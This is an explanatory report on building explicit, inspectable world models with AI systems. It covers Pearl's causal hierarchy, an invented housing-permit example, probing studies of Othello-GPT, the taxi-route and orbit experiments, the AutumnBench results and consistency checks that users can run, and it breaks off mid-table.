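# Building explicit world models with AI systems and reasoning from them

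## What a world model is and what it is used for

A world model represents how some part of the world works, so that a person or machine can use it to predict what will happen next, or what would happen if someone acted differently. Engineers use one to calculate whether a planned bridge will carry a train, and epidemiologists use one to estimate how closing schools would affect an outbreak. In both cases, trying an action on the model is cheaper and safer than trying it in the world. People have mostly written these models by hand, which is slow. Now that AI systems can read documents and write programs, researchers are asking how much of this work the systems can take over, and whether the models they produce are good enough to guide decisions.

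### Three meanings of the term

AI researchers use "world model" for three different things, and arguments about the subject often mix them up.

Some researchers use "world model" to mean structure inside a trained neural network. A network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each input, it also produces a set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Training may leave an encoding of the world in these numbers that nobody wrote there. Any such encoding is the network's implicit world model. How much of this structure networks contain is disputed. In Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, the computer scientist Angjoo Kanazawa says that language models already have a very good world model which researchers do not understand, while Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old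 Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* favours the view that they hold "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole.

Researchers in robotics and video generation usually mean a learned simulator: a network that takes the present state of an environment and an action, and predicts the state that follows. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution,

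p(s′, o′, r | s, a),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, o′ what the agent will then observe and r the reward it receives. A robot can use such a simulator to try out several movements before it makes one. The action is the important part. Yunzhu Li of Columbia University, in Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, defines a world model as any system capable of "action-conditioned future prediction". He would therefore exclude video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which learned from footage without labels for actions and so cannot show what a different action would have led to. OpenAI has called Sora a world simulator, and Zidan and colleagues report that the debate continues.

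An explicit world model is a written, inspectable representation of how part of the world works, from which people or machines can derive answers. It may be a causal diagram, a set of equations or a program. Readers can point to a line they think is wrong, change it and see which answers change. They cannot do this with a learned simulator, because the rules that produce its video are in the weights. This report is about explicit world models and discusses the other two senses of the term only where they are relevant.

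Most AI systems that might help write explicit models are language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed them to the network. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The procedure scores only the prediction, regardless of how the network computes it. Live Science's statement that language models "simply predict the most likely next word" describes this stage fairly but leaves out the later ones. Developers then train the network on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks. They also connect it to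 tools so that it can search for documents, write and run programs, and read the output.

With these additions, a system can answer a question about rents, for example, in two ways. It can rely on regularities in past data without representing what produces them (pattern prediction), or it can write down the causes at work and derive the answer from them (model-based reasoning). The reply may read the same either way.

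### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual questions

Whether the difference matters depends on the question. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) calls this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy and describes its levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

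A prediction question is about what to expect after an observation. For example, a shopkeeper who sees a customer buy toothpaste may reasonably conclude that the customer is more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that x was observed. To answer a prediction question, a model needs only a joint probability distribution over the variables, which describes how often each combination of values occurs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that observational data are enough to construct this distribution.

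An intervention question is about what would happen if someone changed something, such as what a shop's sales would be if it doubled its price. Past sales figures do not settle this, even if the shop once charged that much, because it had its reasons for doing so then and customers may react differently now. Pearl uses a "do" operator to write the probability of y when someone sets x, rather than just observes it, as P(y | do(x)). An analyst can estimate this probability from a randomized trial. Without a trial, the analyst needs a model that specifies which variables cause which, usually as a diagram with arrows from cause to effect.

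A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. In Pearl's example, Joe spent two years at college and earns a certain salary, and the question is what he would earn if he had finished. No experiment can answer this for Joe, because nobody can rerun his past. To answer it, a model needs structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of background conditions that the model does not explain. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) defines intervening on a variable as replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Asking a counterfactual means making the same replacement while holding the background conditions at their actual values.

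A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. Pearl wrote in January 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. He was writing about systems that fitted curves to data. Developers now train language models on text that contains reports of experiments, economics textbooks and many other causal arguments written by people, so these models have more to go on than passive records. Observational data alone, in any quantity, still do not determine the answer to an intervention question, whoever is doing the reasoning.

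### A town deciding whether to permit more homes

A small case makes this concrete. The towns in it, and all their numbers, are invented.

The council of a quiet town is deciding whether to permit enough building to add 4% to its stock of homes in a year. It wants to know what would happen to rents. Its explicit model has one equation:

rent change (%) = d − b

Here b is the percentage of homes added, and d measures demand as the percentage by which rents would rise if nobody built anything. d is 10 in booming towns and 2 in quiet ones. Builders build more where demand is higher, so booming towns have been adding 4% a year and quiet towns 1%.

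| Case | Demand d | Homes added b | Rent change d − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booming towns, observed | 10 | 4 | +6% |
| Quiet towns, observed | 2 | 1 | +1% |
| A quiet town that adds 4% | 2 | 4 | −2% |

Suppose an analyst has only the observed building and rent figures. Towns that add 4% see rents rise 6%, and towns that add 1% see them rise 1%. A straight line through those two points predicts that rents in the quiet town will rise 6% if it adds 4%, so a council that wants lower rents would refuse the permits. The world model predicts that rents will fall 2%, which would lead the council to grant them.

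The line is useful for prediction. If the analyst knows only that a town added 4% to its homes, 6% is the right guess for its rents, because a town that builds so much is almost certainly booming. But the council is asking about an intervention, and permits do not turn a quiet town into a booming one. In the terms of *The Causal Description Gap*, the council replaces the rule that builders follow demand with the constant b = 4, and leaves d and the rent equation unchanged.

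Demand here affects both building and rents, and a common cause of this sort, when the analyst has not recorded it, is what statisticians call confounding. Where the analyst has recorded it, Pearl gives the standard correction:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

The formula takes the outcome at each level z of the common cause and averages these outcomes, weighted by how common each level is. If half of all towns are booming and a national law made every town add 4%, the model gives +6% in the booming half and −2% in the other, an average of +2%. By contrast, the towns that now choose to add 4% see +6%.

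No quiet town in the data has ever added 4%, though, so the figure of −2% comes only from the equation, which assumes that each point of building takes a point off rents in every town. An equation in which rents rise 6% in booming towns and 1% in quiet ones, regardless of building, fits the same observations just as well and gives +1% for the quiet town. The council's model may also leave out a cause. If new homes draw in new residents, d rises with b, and rents will fall by less than 2% or not at all. That would be a structural error, meaning that the model contains the wrong variables or causes, and measuring d more exactly would not fix it. Writing the model down does not make it true, but it lets a councillor see the doubtful assumption and ask for evidence.

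A counterfactual question needs one more term, u, for whatever was peculiar to one town in one year. The rent change is then d − b + u. Last year a certain quiet town added 1% and its rents rose 1.5%, perhaps because a small employer moved in. Since 1.5 = 2 − 1 + u, u was 0.5. If the town had added 4% instead, u would still have been 0.5, and the rent change would have been 2 − 4 + 0.5, a fall of 1.5%. For a quiet town that adds 4% and has no known peculiarities, the council's forecast is still a fall of 2%.

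### From Craik to neural networks

The council's procedure follows a pattern that the psychologist Kenneth Craik described in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). In his account, a person reasons by translating an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, inferring further symbols from them, and translating those back into events. Craik thought that machines did the same thing, and one of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Its pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea, but they add together oscillations of different frequencies much as the tide does, and so trace the height of the water at a given place. A model must share what Craik called relation-structure with its object, meaning that it has to work in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He supposed that the brain carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, and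 can try out alternatives there first. He also warned that any working model is bound to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. The best known is in SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd built at MIT around 1970. As Winograd (1971) describes it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, a person typed English sentences, and the program moved toy blocks in a simulated scene and answered questions about them. Its model held the shape, size, colour and location of each object, rules for grasping and stacking, and a record of its own goals. When a user asked why it had cleared off a cube, it looked in this record and answered with the larger goal that the action had served. The sample conversation also shows the model's limits. The program could confirm that a block can support a pyramid,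 because it found a case in the scene. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support another pyramid, it found no case and replied that it did not know. The user then told it to stack two pyramids, and it tried and failed.

One person can describe a table of blocks, but according to Quanta Magazine, hand-built models of this kind could not cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. He held that "the world is its own best model". He thought a robot should keep looking at its surroundings and react, instead of maintaining a description that will be incomplete or out of date. A historical study with the same title as his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later protest that his target was the representation schemes of traditional AI and that a robot may well contain partial models of the world,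 although people often think he rejected representation altogether. His objection is strongest where looking is easy, as with a table of blocks. It is weaker for questions such as what rents the quiet town would have if it had built more, because nobody can observe those rents.

World models returned with neural networks, which did not need anyone to write the rules. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a network could learn a compressed simulation of its environment and that an agent could train entirely inside it. Zidan and colleagues trace later developments to the Dreamer agents, which learn behaviour by simulating its results, and to DeepMind's MuZero, which reached superhuman play in several games without access to the rules. MuZero's model is efficient because it predicts only the quantities that matter for planning, but it contains nothing like SHRDLU's list of objects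 for a person to read. Learned models can therefore handle a wider range of environments than hand-written ones, but they are harder to read. Language models might offer both range and legibility, because they produce text, and a causal diagram or a program can be written as text.

### The steps of the work

Suppose the quiet town's council asks an AI system to help build its housing model. The work has six steps, and the system could do some or most of each.

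1. Draft the model. Someone has to decide from documents and from people who know the town which variables and causes belong in it, and choose a modelling language, the notation and rules in which to write it, such as causal diagrams or differential equations.
2. Write the draft as a program, so that a computer can derive its answers. AI systems now write such programs. Where the model involves chance, the result may be a probabilistic program, one with random choices that defines a probability distribution and that its users can condition on evidence.
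3. Test the program against held-out data, observations that the builders kept back while they were building and use only for this purpose. A few quiet towns that once built heavily would be worth more to the council than a hundred further booming ones.
4. Compare rival models, which are different models offered for the same question. The equation in which building has no effect on rents is a rival to d − b, and the two may remain tied until someone finds the right observation.
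5. Use the model to answer intervention and counterfactual questions and to plan, for instance to find how much building would keep rents level. In a quiet town, d − b = 0 gives 2%.
6. Decide how far to rely on the answers. A council that acts on a bad model harms one town, and its neighbours can learn from the result. If hundreds of councils consult the same public model, one that many people or institutions treat as the common reference for decisions, a single structural error enters all their housing plans at once, and there may be no town left that did otherwise and could show the mistake.

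## How to tell model-based reasoning from pattern prediction

A system can predict well without representing anything about what it predicts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example, based on the game Connect Four, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose the board is 1,000 rows high and a program picks each column at random. The program keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Someone who checked only whether the moves were legal would conclude that the program had almost mastered the game.

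Vafa and colleagues prove that if a system is right about every possible next move in every position, it has recovered the rules completely. But a system that is nearly always right may have recovered almost none of them. Kepler's ellipses similarly gave the positions of the planets very accurately, but only Newton's laws explained the ellipses and could also be applied to other problems. The analyst's straight line in the town example had the same weakness. Researchers therefore have to test something other than accuracy on familiar data to tell the two kinds of system apart.

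### Reading a board from a network's activations

One approach is to look inside the network. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, each move must trap and flip some of the opponent's discs, so whether a move is legal depends on where both players' discs are. The researchers trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). But as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this accuracy doesn't show whether the network relies on superficial statistics of move lists or keeps track of the board.

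Li and colleagues tested this with probes. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, in this case the contents of each square. If its predictions are correct on new games, the activations contain that information. But a powerful probe might learn to compute the board from traces of the move list, and then the world model would be in the probe rather than the network. Simple probes therefore give better evidence than complicated ones, but Li and colleagues got their best results with the more complicated, non-linear kind.

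Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network encodes each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty, rather than as black, white or empty. With these labels, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, can recover the board. They trained their probes on 3.5 million games, tested them on 1,000 others, and compared the results with probes of an untrained network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that a linear probe works even on a single-layer network.

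A probe shows that information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activations to represent a different board, and its predicted moves changed to suit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the encoded board helps to cause the moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) ran the Othello task with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and finding that the models learned similar features of it.

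A network can keep track of the board without having a coherent model of the game. In 2024, researchers who examined Othello-GPT's internal computations concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", rules that each cover only a few squares or situations. The two findings are compatible, because enough local rules can together produce the right board in nearly every ordinary game. But they would lead us to expect different results if someone used the network for something else.

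In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks had kept enough information about the board to find the next move, and tended not to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. One would expect this from training that scores only the next move.

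### Taxi routes and orbits

Behavioural tests do not require access to activations. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The first was trained only on shortest routes, the second on shortest routes with the street lengths slightly altered to imitate traffic, and the third on random walks. All three scored very well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

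Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks recognized when different routes led to the same place. A driver at a given corner has the same ways to continue regardless of how they got there. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same corner with the same destination. The researchers call this sequence compression, and score the share of such pairs that a network handles correctly. Their second measure, sequence distinction, uses routes that end in different situations. Some continuation must be possible after one route but not the other, and the measure checks whether the network accepts it only where it is possible. Because that continuation may be many turns long, a test of single turns can miss the failure.

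| Trained on | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Recall in the table is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network identified. The first two networks fail both measures although they pass the older tests in the second and third columns, one of which is a probe like the one used on Othello-GPT. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To rule out that the network had the right map and sometimes miswrote a turn, they added random errors to correct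 routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

The last column shows the practical effect of forcing a network off its route. At each turn there was a 10% chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with another legal one, as a road closure might, and the network then had to find its way from there. For the network trained on shortest routes, even a 1% chance per turn cut valid routes from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. It had seen far more of the city's possible journeys, including ones nobody would choose. Data from experts cover a narrow range of situations, and Othello showed the same pattern. A network trained on championship games failed on both measures and broke down when forced into unusual moves, whereas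 one trained on randomly generated games did well.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about the seating order of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the same further clues as allowed only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a general language model, like a small network trained on one task, can combine high accuracy with low coherence. The measures apply only to worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules, which the examiner must already know. They also depend on a threshold, since a network gives every turn some probability and the researchers have to decide how small a probability counts as rejection. Vafa and colleagues used 1% and checked other values.

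In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues studied planetary orbits instead of streets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict the planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then gave the network a new task that is easy for anyone who knows Newton's laws. They trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Finally, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does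 not include distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The paper's appendix partly addresses the objection that the task was unfair. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions, yet the force depends on it. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test system in the training examples, so that only the effect of distance remained to be worked out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but the formulas were still wrong. The paper cites earlier work in which a neural network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity, so the failure does not extend to neural networks in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the ordinary network failed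 after 20 billion tokens of training, which the original experiment left unanswered.

A smaller experiment tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the model 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the missing values. Most predictions were poor. Because the experiment covered only five systems and left the quantity unlabelled, it is weak evidence about how well the models could apply Newton's law if asked. It does suggest that a model trained on text containing a law won't necessarily use that law when a problem is presented as a list of numbers.

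These results do not entirely settle how far training on predictions helps with new tasks, either. For Othello, the researchers fitted networks to many small sets of invented labels that depended only on the board, then measured whether the networks made the same predictions for identical boards and different predictions for different boards. A network trained to predict moves on millions of games did no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and did worse at separating different boards. Yet when both networks were given more examples and a natural question to answer, which was whether one colour had more discs than the other, the trained network reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. Learning to predict moves had therefore helped with a new task, even though it had not produced a clean representation of the board.

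### New questions about a familiar environment

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the training data. People who use general AI systems can't do that, and they usually want to know whether a system can work out how something unfamiliar behaves. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of this called WorldTest. The system first explores an environment with no goal or score. It can act, wait, or reset the environment, and it decides when to stop exploring. It then gets a specific task in a changed version of the environment, one it can do only if it has learned how the environment works. The test scores only the system's actions, so the system can represent the environment in any form.

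Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds in which coloured squares move, grow or react to clicks. Each world comes with three tasks, 129 in all. In one, part of the screen is hidden and the system picks the correct contents from six options. In another, a rule changes partway through and the system must say when. In the third, the system must find a series of actions that produces a given arrangement. The rule-change task is close to a counterfactual question, because the system must compare what it sees with what would have happened under the old rules.

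| | Overall score |
|---|---|
| People (80th percentile on each problem) | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% |
| o3 | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% |

Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent model in the table, to check newer systems. It scored 55.8% on planning and 44.2% on hidden squares, where guessing would give about 17%. On detecting a changed rule it scored only 19.8%, slightly below o3. In 12 of the 43 worlds, every model still failed every task. Developers have produced stronger models since Opus 4.6 was released in early 2026, so the table does not show the limit of what AI systems can do.

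The human score also needs careful interpretation. Twenty people attempted each problem, while each model had only one attempt. The researchers used the 80th-percentile human score on each problem because they believed many paid volunteers make little effort, so the result represents a composite of engaged participants rather than a typical person. People saw a moving picture, whereas the models read each screen as a table of colour names. Rewording the instructions changed the models' scores, but by much less than the gap between models and people.

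What participants did during exploration is more informative than the ranking. People often reset the world and repeated nearly the same actions with one small difference, a way to isolate the effect of that difference. The models rarely did this, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. But poor exploration is only part of the explanation. Claude 4 Sonnet's actions triggered 82.5% of the worlds' rules at least once, against 92.5% for people, so it had seen most of the rules in operation. Warrier and colleagues also found that some models wrote in their notes that the test contradicted a rule they had inferred, then answered from the old rule anyway.

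An agent given the true program of each world also scored well below the human figure on all three tasks. A correct model is therefore not enough for a high score. The agent must also use it well, so a low score alone does not show that a system failed to learn how the world works.

### The argument that capable agents must have a model

Some researchers think such failures must disappear as systems become more capable, because general competence requires a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models* and present it as an answer to Rodney Brooks's objection to world models.

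The theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state completely, can eventually get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability of each next state, given the current state and action, stays the same over time. Here, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities, P(s′ | s, a). The agent takes a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

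Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent in the following sense. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1, for example, it achieves at least 90% of what is possible. They prove that someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then work out each probability P with an error of at most

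√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when the goal depth n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. Greater depth can make up for lower reliability, so an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) still gives an error of about 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals of depth 1,001.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some probability p, which the observer does not know. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever ten times, after committing to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent commits through its first action, so it needs at least two actions to choose from. It must also be able to return to the lever after each pull, so every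 state has to be reachable. A competent agent chooses the likelier outcome. If p is 0.7, "more than k" is likelier for every k up to 6, and "at most k" is likelier from 7 onwards. The observer offers the goal for each k in turn, sees the agent switch at 7, and estimates p as 7/10. More pulls give a finer estimate, and an agent that is not perfectly competent may switch slightly too early or too late. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model.

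The competence assumption is strong, since no real agent is good at every goal of a given depth. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents became good at deeper goals.

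The theorem connects a world model to competence over many goals rather than accuracy at one, which is consistent with the Manhattan results. The network trained on shortest routes could satisfy one sort of goal but failed once detours made the goals more varied, so it was not competent in the theorem's sense. The network that handled detours also had a more coherent map.

The theorem is less conclusive for language models, because Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model, however well it performs. Training on next-token prediction therefore does not bring a language model under the theorem, though later training on long tasks might. Someone would have to show that the language model was competent over long and varied goals in the environment in question. This would be hard to show for a housing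 market, since nobody observes its whole state and its behaviour changes over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models normally do. However, the world model recovered from a partly random agent is less accurate.

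The theorem leaves three further gaps. First, a competent agent might treat a rare outcome as impossible, because with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound for an outcome with probability 0.01 is about 0.015. Second, the recovered model gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but if two things change in the same step, it may not show which caused the other. Third, the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent plans with one. Even if a language model met every condition, a council would have to extract the world model through a long series of questions, and would get a table of probabilities with no explanation of where they came from.

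### Checks a user can run

Users can test a language model by asking it several related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent, as they should be if the system derives them from one world model. This does not require reading the system's activations or building a grid world to test it in, which most users cannot do. Users also do not need to know the right answers, so the test works for forecasts whose outcome is years away.

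The simplest check is whether a system's answers obey the rules of probability. Suppose a system tells the invented town's council that there is a 60% chance that rents will rise next year and, asked separately, a 55% chance that they will not. If it had to buy bets at these prices, someone could sell it a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if rents rise, and another for 55p that pays £1 if they do not. The seller would collect £1.15 and pay out £1 whatever happened, for a certain profit of 15p. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that one exists whenever a set of probabilities is incoherent.

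Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked language models for the probabilities of events defined from stock returns, then computed the largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. The answers were substantially incoherent. The incoherence grew when the events had more logical connections with one another, and adding irrelevant details to the question could make it ten times as large. The effect of irrelevant details matters in ordinary use because people's questions often contain them.

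A council could also test whether a system averages correctly over something uncertain. Say the system puts the chance of a large employer arriving at 30%, the chance of a rent rise if it arrives at 90%, and the chance of a rise if it does not at 40%. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a rise must be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

If the system answers 70% when asked directly, at least one of its four answers is wrong. But a single discrepancy could be noise, since the system might answer 60% to a different wording of the same question. The council should therefore ask each question in several wordings and compare the spread of the answers with the gap between 70% and 55%. If the direct answers range from 50% to 75%, they are too unstable to support any conclusion about coherence. Direct answers that stay between 68% and 72% across wordings do conflict with the 55%.

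*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies this test to frontier models and separates the part of the discrepancy caused by rewording from the part that persists. Within every model tested, answers with large discrepancies tended to be inaccurate, so a large discrepancy is a reason to distrust the answers involved. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence, either between models or within one model across wordings of the same question, so users cannot assume that it has made the probabilities consistent.

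Incoherent answers do not prove that a system has no world model, since people give them too. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that when people judge the probabilities of three or more possibilities that cover every case, the total tends to exceed one, and it cites work that finds similar patterns in language models. It also points out that the probability a language model assigns to the first token of an answer need not match the answer it would write out, so how coherent a system appears can depend on how the examiner reads its probabilities.

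Causal questions need a different check, because a system can obey every rule of probability and still confuse observing with intervening. The council could ask what change in rents to expect in a town about which it knows only that the number of homes grew by 4%, and then what would happen to rents in its own town if it permitted 4% more homes. If the system predicts a 6% rise both times, it has probably repeated the correlation. Two different answers are a better sign, but the system may only have recognized the wording of a familiar textbook example, so it helps to ask about a case that is unlikely to be in its training data.

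The most demanding check is to change a premise and see what else changes. The council might tell the system to suppose that each percentage point of new homes takes only half a point off rents. In a quiet town, where demand adds 2%, building 4% then changes rents by 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0%, instead of lowering them by 2%. The amount of building needed to keep rents level also rises from 2% to 4%. A system that revises the first answer but still gives 2% for the second has not applied the new premise consistently. AutumnBench comes closest to measuring this, and the models it tested often detected a contradiction without revising the predictions that depended on the old rule.

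A system can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The council's equation and its rival both give coherent answers but disagree about the effect of building. Consistency checks can catch a system that is not reasoning from any single model, but they cannot show whether the model is true. They are also laborious, because the user has to infer from dozens of answers whether one model produced them. If the system writes the model out as a program and computes its answers with it, all the answers come from the same assumptions.

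## Choosing a form for the model and drafting it from documents and experts

Once the council has decided to have its housing model written out, it needs to choose a form. The form limits which questions the model can answer and determines how much work people must do before getting any answers.

### Six forms

| Form | What it contains | Questions it can answer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
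| Linked notes | Pages of text on separate topics, with sources and links between pages | None by calculation: a reader or a language model has to infer the answer | Little to start, but contradictions between pages are easy to miss |
| Spreadsheet | Numbers and formulas, often year by year | Prediction, and intervention if the formulas follow causes | Little, but the reasons for a formula are often missing |
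| Causal diagram with probabilities | Variables, arrows from cause to effect, and the probability of each value given the direct causes | Prediction and intervention, and counterfactuals if structural equations replace the probabilities | Many probabilities to estimate |
| Causal loop diagram | Variables and arrows with plus or minus signs, including arrows that form loops | The direction of an intervention's effect, if every path has the same sign | Quick to draw, but hard for beginners to draw correctly |
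| Stock-and-flow model | Quantities that accumulate (stocks), the rates that change them (flows), and equations for both | Prediction and intervention, and counterfactuals if the modeller holds background conditions fixed | An equation and numbers for every link |
| Agent-based simulation | Many simulated people or firms, each following rules | The same as a stock-and-flow model, over repeated runs | Rules and data for every kind of agent, and results that are hard to trace to one rule |

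The third column gives the most that each form allows. A spreadsheet recalculates rents whenever someone types in a new figure for homes, whether its formula is the analyst's straight line or d − b. But only d − b represents a cause, so only the spreadsheet that uses it can answer the council's question.

A causal diagram with probabilities makes the causes explicit but needs many numbers. If three yes-or-no causes affect whether rents rise, someone has to estimate the chance of a rise for each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of causes. With ten causes, there are 1,024 combinations. These diagrams also normally exclude loops, so a modeller who thinks rents and building affect each other has to draw each variable once for every year.

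Causal loop diagrams and stock-and-flow models represent feedback loops directly. They come from system dynamics, a field that grew out of Jay Forrester's work around 1960 on how feedback makes a system change over time. The dissertation *Human-guided, AI-accelerated system dynamics via pipeline algebra* attributes the field's low adoption to the labour of drawing the loop diagram, checking its logic and turning it into a model that runs, each of which takes specialized skill.

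Agent-based simulations are worth the extra work when differences between individuals matter, as when wealthy newcomers outbid existing tenants. *A Research Agenda for Joint Epistemic Model Building*, an exploratory essay written partly with Claude, proposes this form for problems such as policing protected areas of the ocean, where fishing fleets, coastal communities and patrol vessels respond to one another.

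### The town's rents in two forms

A causal loop diagram of the town might have four arrows:

- homes added → rents (−)
- rents → homes added (+)
- homes added → new residents (+)
- new residents → rents (+)

A plus means the two variables move in the same direction, so it also applies when less of one leads to less of the other. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) notes that students often find this confusing. Multiplying the signs around a loop gives the loop's sign. Building lowers rents and lower rents discourage building, so the first loop is negative, and modellers call it balancing because it counteracts a change. The loop through new residents has three plus signs, so it is positive, and modellers call it reinforcing because it amplifies a change.

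If the council permits more homes, one path lowers rents and the other raises them. The diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is, so nobody can tell from it which is larger.

A stock-and-flow model can answer this. Its stocks are the number of homes and the level of rents, which starts at 100. Homes added flow into the first stock, and each year's rent change, d − b, flows into the second. (To keep the arithmetic simple, rents change by points of the index rather than by percentages.) One more equation covers the new residents:

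next year's demand = 2 + k × (homes added this year − 1)

Here k is the number of points of demand that each extra point of building brings in. Suppose the council permits 4% this year and the usual 1% next year. Because the council sets the amount of building in both years, we can ignore the arrow from rents to homes added. As before, all the numbers are invented.

| Building | k | Rents after one year | Rents after two years |
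|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, then 1% | any | 101 | 102 |
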